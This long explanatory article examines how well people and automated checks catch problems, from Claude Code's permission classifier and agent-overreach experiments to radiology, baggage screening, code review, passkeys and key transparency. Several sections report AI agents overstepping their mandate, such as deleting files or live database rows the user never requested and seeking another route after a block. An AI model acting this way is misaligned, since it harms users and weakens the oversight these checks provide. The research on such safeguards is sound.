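The classifier's score has the same gap, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it published the figures when announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts by default.

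In March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It worked in two stages, a quick yes-or-no judgment and then a more careful look at whatever the quick one flagged. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the safe actions. The careful stage removed most of these false alarms but also let through more actions that should have been blocked. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine cases.

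Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate and an 89% detection rate, the classifier would block about 40 safe actions and 9 dangerous ones, so fewer than one block in five would stop a dangerous action. A warning that was wrong this often would soon annoy people, but here the agent receives the block and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms therefore bother the user much less than they would in a browser.

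### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how much harm each session's actions had done and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm included, for example, deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

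These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 manual sessions and 63 classifier sessions involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 classifier sessions, perhaps because longer unattended runs looked odd more often, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval because their work was risky.

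Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have triggered a prompt, because users can set rules that let commands run without approval. The classifier mode suspends the broadest of these rules. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the two modes as people use them than about how well people read prompts.

### An experiment where people refused more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all Americans who didn't work in software, each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and only about 6% of the necessary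 ones.

| Action outside the request | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

Many people would welcome the call to the airport, so approving it is hardly a failure. Without it, the group blocked 68%.

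Several differences could explain why these people refused much more often than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a shell command is hard to understand for someone who doesn't know the syntax. More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants were often reminded that refusing was sometimes right. They also had no other work to do. The short session probably wasn't the main reason, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% even early on.

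Yan also tried reducing the number of prompts. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions in advance and passed 10 to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so having fewer prompts didn't help, at least in a session that took minutes.

A third group wrote standing rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent requested approval. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far, more than either of the other groups. Yan's experiment can't show why, and some of this group joined after random assignment had ended.

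Careful approval also takes time. The first group spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, 200 prompts a day would take 26 minutes.

### What developers say they do

Developers say they read some approval requests more carefully than others. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges.

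People can handle hundreds of prompts by reading only the risky commands carefully, but only if they notice the risk while skimming. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was supposed to be plainly dangerous.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

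Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they approve. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving more without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types.

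Both surveys relied on volunteers and on what they remembered or were willing to admit. Records of actual reviews show a similar decline in care, though for code rather than permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), still found an effect of experience after accounting for the date and the size of the change. Reviewers may also have learned to get better work out of the agents, so more approvals don't necessarily mean that more mistakes got through.

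In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an agent to write short Python functions. Some functions had a planted defect that the automatic tests didn't detect, and the programmers had been told that passing the tests guaranteed only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

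When the tests failed and a comment explained the problem, the programmers readily noticed it, but this made them vigilant only briefly. They caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, but the pattern is a concern for agent approvals because a developer may approve many safe commands between two dangerous ones.

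Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents from public complaints about coding agents in three companies' issue trackers. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 cases the person noticed only after the damage. These counts don't measure how often people prevent harm, because Yan selected cases where control had broken down and people have little reason to report a command they refused. In 17 of the 30 cases, a safeguard existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Some of these users may have been less careful because they believed the software was protecting them.

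### What the classifier doesn't know

The classifier now does most of this checking in Claude Code. In its documentation, Anthropic lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions, and warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In March, the company wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment suggests that few people are that careful, but it used clearly dangerous commands, whereas many actions are harmful only because of something the user knows and hasn't said.

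In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers of three coding agents on requests that leave some limits unstated. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying that only her own files should go. The researchers counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything the test's answer key did not allow.

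| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These results are far worse than Anthropic's 89% and 0.4%, but the tasks were much harder. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that weren't in the user's request or anything the agent had read, so the checkers had to guess. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

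A user reviewing the command has an advantage here because she knows which files are hers. That knowledge would help only if the prompt showed whose files the command would delete and she read it. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this advantage, and neither did Yang and colleagues, who studied only software.

A user can instead state the limit at the start. When the researchers added the missing rule to each request and had Claude Code's checker judge the same actions again, the share of out-of-scope actions it approved fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. They then had all three agents redo the tasks from the beginning with the rules included, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

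## Do people check better when checking is their job?

Most of the people in the experiments so far were trying to do something else, such as pay a bill, shop or write code. Radiologists who read screening mammograms and officers who examine X-rays of luggage have no other task to get back to. They are trained and paid to look, and may have to answer for what they miss. But nearly everything they look at is harmless. Only about 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer.

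### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search simulated X-rays of baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

Psychologists already knew that people are poor at vigilance, or watching for a rare signal. In older vigilance experiments, the signal could appear and vanish while someone's attention drifted. The low-prevalence effect is more surprising because it occurs even when people can look at each picture for as long as they like.

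Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Each planted case went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

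| | In the clinic (about 1% had cancer) | In the test session (50% had cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the test session, all six radiologists found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should care more about patients who seem real. But people may look harder during a three-hour test than on an ordinary working day, and the experiment can't rule that out.

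Even in the clinic, these radiologists caught 70% of the planted cancers, while Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but training and undivided attention probably help.

### A higher bar for saying yes

The usual explanation for the low-prevalence effect is that people who rarely find anything start to demand stronger evidence before they say yes. This shift in threshold, which researchers call a criterion shift, increases misses but reduces false alarms, whereas tiredness should increase both. The radiologists' results fit a shift in threshold, although the drop in false alarms could be due to chance.

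People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage searches, reports that searchers then look at fewer objects in each picture and answer "no" faster.

Haste isn't the whole cause, though. Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags, in an experiment whose abstract Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. People raised too many false alarms but didn't give their frequent "yes" answers any faster, so their threshold had moved in the other direction without any rush.

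A high threshold can be reasonable when targets are rare. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer. At the clinic's rates in the table, they would find 21 cancers and flag 1,994 healthy women. At the test session's rates, they would find about 26 and flag 2,692. Finding five more cancers would mean about 700 more false alarms, though the real numbers would differ because the planted cases weren't typical of ordinary screening. Many people would accept that trade, but nobody chose the clinic's threshold by weighing it. The threshold seems to have come from the radiologists' daily experience of finding nothing.

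The threshold may also explain only part of the gap. The radiologists' d′, the measure of sensitivity used in the experiment on AI labels, was about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the test session. If only their threshold had changed, their miss rate would have risen from 12% in the test session to about 17% in the clinic, but it was 30%. The rest of the gap could be chance, since the clinic's figures come from just 100 readings, or it could be lapses of attention.

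*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such lapses. The researchers analyzed 60 people who searched online for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and minds wandered more in the 10% group. In most of the analyses, the target's prevalence added little to predicting misses once mind wandering was taken into account.

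Dewis and colleagues still think prevalence has some direct effect, because their evidence against a direct effect was weak and two decades of research support one. Their participants searched for letters at home for £12, which is duller than reading mammograms, so mind wandering may matter less in a clinic.

### Planting things to find

If people miss targets because targets are rare, one remedy is to show them targets more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

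Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the image was fake. This gives screeners something to find. It also lets the airport estimate their detection rate, which is otherwise hard to know because nobody counts the weapons they miss.

Good evidence supports using planted images to measure screeners' performance. At one European airport, 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted images over four years. Roughly 100 images were enough to give a fairly reliable score for one screener, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Screeners' scores also predicted how well they did when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

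Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether planted images make screeners better at finding real weapons. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searching for rare Ts missed fewer of them when the researchers added known targets to the task and gave feedback on them. But when people had to find both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Planting pictures of guns may therefore do little to help screeners find an unusual bomb.

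People are especially likely to miss unusual items because each kind of threat can be far rarer than threats as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

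*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared planted cases with having two people read every case, which is more expensive. The planted cases shifted people's thresholds for flagging a case but didn't clearly improve their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue any more than a second reader did. A hospital that only wants fewer misses may be content with a lower threshold, but it will have to follow up more false alarms.

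### When software has already looked

Many professionals who check images now see software recommendations alongside them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, defines automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

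*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far radiologists follow wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what a breast image shows. Beside each mammogram was a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

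| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

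Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how often the radiologists would have been right without one. The correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the third column, which makes the drop larger than the harm from wrong advice. A wrong rating also isn't necessarily a missed cancer. And radiologists might lose trust in a system that was wrong in 30% of cases if they used it for longer.

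In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing the AI's confidence did little to help people judge chatbot answers in Warren's experiment, but radiologists see far more cases and could learn how reliable its confidence scores are.

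AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten mammogram readers examined cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly flagged.

Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. But they did better with the AI on the cases it wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. Each flag came with a score, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them when they worked alone.

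Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on slightly fewer places per second when they examined the cancers the AI had missed (0.44 compared with 0.47), and for slightly less time. These changes seem too small to explain losing nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

False flags can still mislead people with less experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged something, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

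Experts can still benefit from AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that in earlier studies, readers performed better with AI support than without it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. Both effects can occur because an AI that is usually right helps on most cases and does harm on the few it gets wrong.

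Expert readers in the July 2026 study corrected some of the AI's errors. Those who used the AI got a median of 39% right among the 14 cancers it missed, and the same among the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged. Anthropic's testers were a much weaker second check, refusing only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. The 39% figures don't show whether readers with AI beat the AI alone overall, because they leave out the correct suggestions that readers overruled.

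### Peer reviewers and citations

Journals and conferences rely on peer reviewers, who are experts in their field, to catch errors. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how reviewers check whether a paper's citations support its claims. They interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 others who had published at a major AI or human-computer interaction conference in 2026.

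The reviewers considered citations important but checked only some of them. Those interviewed tended to check citations that supported a paper's central claims, such as its comparison with the best existing methods, and to skip those in the background section. One called checking the literature "primarily the author's responsibility". Another looked up references mainly to learn something.

In the survey, 87.7% of respondents said lack of time made checking difficult, 63.1% mentioned trouble finding the exact passage that was supposed to support the claim, and 43.3% mentioned unfamiliarity with the subject. One interviewee thought that someone who didn't know a field well couldn't verify 90% of the citations in it.

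It's also unclear whether checking citations is part of a reviewer's job. Of the 188 people who consulted reviewer guidelines, 95 said the guidelines didn't explicitly mention checking citations, and only 14 said they had seen detailed instructions. Reviewers who were more aware of such guidance reported checking more citations. That may mean clear instructions help, or just that conscientious reviewers both read the guidelines and check citations.

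These are reviewers' own accounts, and fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey. Chatbot users opened sources far less often than they said they had read them, so reviewers may check even less than they report.

Some errors do get past everyone. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 17,000 papers from leading language technology conferences, which found that roughly 300 cited works that don't exist. They also describe a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. In 2017 Leung and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients, which anyone could have learned by opening the letter and reading for a minute or two.

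### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually have a colleague review each change before it becomes part of a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice among 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company whose technology chief wanted AI to double engineers' output. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

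Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The table applies these shares to the growth in output, starting from 100 changes.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a human | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this rough estimate, the number of changes that received comments rose by two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. So the typical reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, and nearly all the extra changes went through with a silent approval or no human review. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of changes.

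This company had set an unusual target, but reviewing has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no sign of AI use. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

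At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reversed an earlier change, called reverts, did not rise. A rise could have meant that more mistakes were getting through. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say it can't rule out hidden problems.

Developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and choose to undo the change instead of repairing it, so the revert rate doesn't capture undiscovered security holes or code that works but will be hard to maintain. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but the share of changes reverted stayed flat because the number of changes grew faster. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than changes in general, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written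 change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

If quality really did hold up, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the AI may have written better code, or the human reviewers may never have caught many serious mistakes. These explanations would have very different implications for a company deciding whether to keep human review, but the revert figures can't show which are true.

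## What can replace a check that people skip?

Trained checkers seem to do better than people who are busy with something else, but even they miss many of the rare cases they are looking for. Designers have therefore tried to ask less of people. Software can do the whole check itself, stop people from continuing until they have done it, or put the evidence where they can read it in seconds.

### Leaving the decision to the browser

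A customer can type her password into any page that asks for it, so she has to judge whether the page belongs to her bank. With a passkey, her device checks this for her. A passkey is a key pair that her phone, computer or password manager creates for one website. The site gets the public key, and the private key stays with her. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the browser adds the address of the page she is on. Her device looks for a passkey made for that address, asks her to unlock it with a fingerprint or PIN, and signs the number and address together. The site then checks the signature with the public key.

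Suppose a bank customer who signs in with a passkey lands on "bankofthevvest.com", the forgery from the experiment by Dhamija and colleagues that uses two v's in place of the w. The browser finds no passkey for that address, so her device signs nothing. She doesn't have to notice the v's, and she has no secret to type into the page by mistake.

An account with a passkey is only as secure as the weakest login the site accepts. Many sites with passkeys still accept passwords, in case people lose their phones. Criminals can use a forged page to tell users that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for their passwords, much like the fake "upgrade" notice that replaced the bank customers' pictures. A site can refuse passwords, but customers who lose their devices then need another way to prove who they are, and criminals can attack that too.

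HTTP Strict Transport Security prevents people from clicking through certificate warnings. A site that uses it instructs the browser to connect only by HTTPS for a set period, often a year. If the site's certificate fails a check during that time, the browser shows an error page with no link for continuing. The rule can't protect a first visit, because the browser hasn't yet received the instruction, so browsers also come with a list of sites whose owners have requested this protection.

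Honest mistakes do more harm under this rule. A bank that forgets to renew its certificate locks out every customer until it does. Most certificate errors are harmless, so a browser that applied the rule to every site would block far more honest connections than attacks. The rule suits sites that manage their certificates well and hold something worth stealing.

### How a public log exposes a false key

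Messaging apps have a harder problem because no certificate authority vouches for each user's key and people rarely compare keys themselves. Key transparency lets the apps do most of the comparing. WhatsApp introduced it in 2023, Apple built a version for iMessage, and Messenger followed in November 2025. Signal released its version, Automatic Key Verification, in August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) compares it to a ledger that anyone can consult at a post office.

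Suppose Bob wants to message Alice, and his phone requests her public key from Signal's server. The server keeps a log of every change to its list of accounts and keys. It can add entries to the end of the log but can't alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

The server can also prove that a particular key is in the log. Meunier and Galicer describe the tree of hashes behind WhatsApp's proofs in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that Alice's key is in the tree, the server sends her entry and one neighboring hash for each level, and Bob's phone uses them to recompute the root. A balanced tree with a billion entries has about 30 levels, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion, so the proof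 needs only about 30 neighboring hashes.

Finding the right entry is quick for the same reason. Signal's server keeps an index of the log as it stood after each entry. If Alice has only one entry, Bob's phone can check whether her name was in the index halfway through the log, which rules out half the entries, and then repeat the check on the remaining half. Finding her entry among a billion takes at most 30 such steps. Alice's phone can follow the same path, so it needs to examine only the entries that Bob's phone would see.

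A proof shows that a key is in the log, but a compromised server could log a false key. Alice's app therefore periodically looks up her entry and compares it with the keys she uses. Bob's phone can't do this because it has no independent record of which keys are hers.

The server could also keep two logs, one with Alice's real key to show her and one with the false key to show Bob. Outside auditors guard against this by checking that each version of the log only adds to the previous one and by signing just one version at each step. Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits do this for Signal, without seeing names, phone numbers or messages. According to Trail of Bits, the app also requires a signature from an auditor that Signal runs itself, and all three must have approved the log within the past seven days. A fully malicious server could therefore show people different logs for at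 most a week before their apps began to display warnings.

| What a compromised server might do | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Send Bob a false key that isn't in the log | Bob's phone finds that the key doesn't match the log |
| Add the false key to the log | Alice's app finds a key that isn't hers |
| Show Alice and Bob different logs | The auditors have signed only one of them |
| Log the false key, then restore the real one | A later lookup shows Bob that the key has changed |

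In the last case, Bob still has to ask Alice about the key change outside the app, because her key would also change if she had re-created her account.

### The tap that remains

Alice's app checks her own entry automatically, but Bob has to start the check of Alice's key. According to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, he does this by opening her profile and choosing "View Safety Number" and then "Verify automatically". If he never does, his phone doesn't compare the key it received with the log, so a server could send him a false key without logging it and go unnoticed.

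Even rare checks can expose a large attack. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is checked at random. A server that substituted keys in 10,000 conversations would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping detection (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). But if it targeted only one journalist's conversation, it would escape 99.9% of the time.

Apple's version requires less attention from users. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* states that warnings "must be rare and accurate", so that users don't have to watch for signs that all is well. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone automatically checks his key and shows any error in their conversation, but only if both of them have turned the feature on.

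Signal's warning is harder to interpret. According to Trail of Bits, if Alice's app finds an unexpected key in her own entry, it shows a message that Automatic Key Verification is "currently unavailable for your device". Faults can also make the feature unavailable. Signal's help page lists a wrong clock as one reason a check may not work, and adds that a missing verification status doesn't indicate a compromised chat. Alice would have trouble telling an attack from a fault, as people do with certificate warnings.

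The check also requires Alice's phone number, so it often doesn't work for people who met on Signal by username. It ties a key to an account but doesn't show who controls it. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*, Russian hackers have targeted Signal accounts through linked devices and recovery keys, which avoids the encryption.

Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, asked 16 WhatsApp users in Germany to try the app's version of the check, which users also had to start by hand. Each participant imagined that a friend had a new phone and wanted some credit card details. They added the friend as a contact and ran the check, which the researchers had deliberately not explained.

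Most participants felt no more secure after the check. One thought it was too fast to be convincing, and another suspected that it "just does some animated thing". A few felt a bit safer. Others felt less safe, some because they thought the check had turned encryption on, so their earlier messages had been sent unprotected.

Half of the 16 people interviewed were friends or relatives of the researchers, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are. But the confusion is understandable, because WhatsApp called the check automatic even though people had to start it themselves. WhatsApp also didn't notify them by default when a contact's key changed, which is when they would need to check again. Fischer and colleagues recommend automating the check completely and showing people a warning only when it detects an attack.

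### Making people think first

When a check needs human judgment and so can't be automated, software can still block people from continuing until they have made some effort, a design called a forcing function. Fischer and colleagues mention a proposal by Herzberg and colleagues to stop high-risk users from exchanging messages until they have compared keys. This would ensure that the comparison happens, but it would also keep a dissident from messaging anyone she couldn't first meet or reach by another trusted route.

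Cognitive forcing functions are meant to make people think before they accept a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several on 199 people. For each pictured meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

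In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

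When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of decisions that followed it from 64% to 48%. People still did much worse on those meals than people without AI.

Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop may be due to chance, or people who think for themselves may also reject some good advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as having to decide first.

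People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less inclined to use them frequently (3.62, compared with 3.78), although this difference wasn't statistically significant. People who liked a system better tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction may pick ones that encourage overreliance.

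Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions findings that forcing can make automation bias worse.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested these functions on the plans that an AI proposes before doing a task. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

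The group that looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but no group differed significantly from the one that had no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumptions questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. The paper's conclusion that these questions work best is therefore weakly supported. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as most helpful, although it did no better than the others.

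### Putting the evidence beside the claim

A forced pause gives people time to think but no new evidence. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took people less effort than doing the task themselves. This suggests that making the check easier would help.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about confidence indicators. The users tended to prefer short quotations from a source, because these took less effort to check. One said she probably wouldn't check a linked source if she was in a rush.

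*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether excerpts are good enough. In the study, 162 people judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third saw an explanation by another AI. The last two columns are estimates based on the reported accuracy and the share of answers people accepted.

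| Help | Average time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without a significant loss of accuracy. They seem to have made people somewhat more suspicious, perhaps because some lacked the necessary facts. The AI explanations saved even more time, but mostly by persuading people to agree. Most of this difference doesn't show in overall accuracy because 70% of the answers were right. The researchers had told the second AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

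Excerpts may work less well for answers that combine facts from different parts of a text. For lists and summaries, people given excerpts did somewhat worse than people given the whole article, though the difference could be due to chance.

Irons and colleagues excluded people who hardly opened the material, so their experiment shows how well people check once they look, not how many would look. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two documents for each claim that people could open in the same window. People overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. In the earlier experiment with the fictional AI Theta, which linked to outside pages, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

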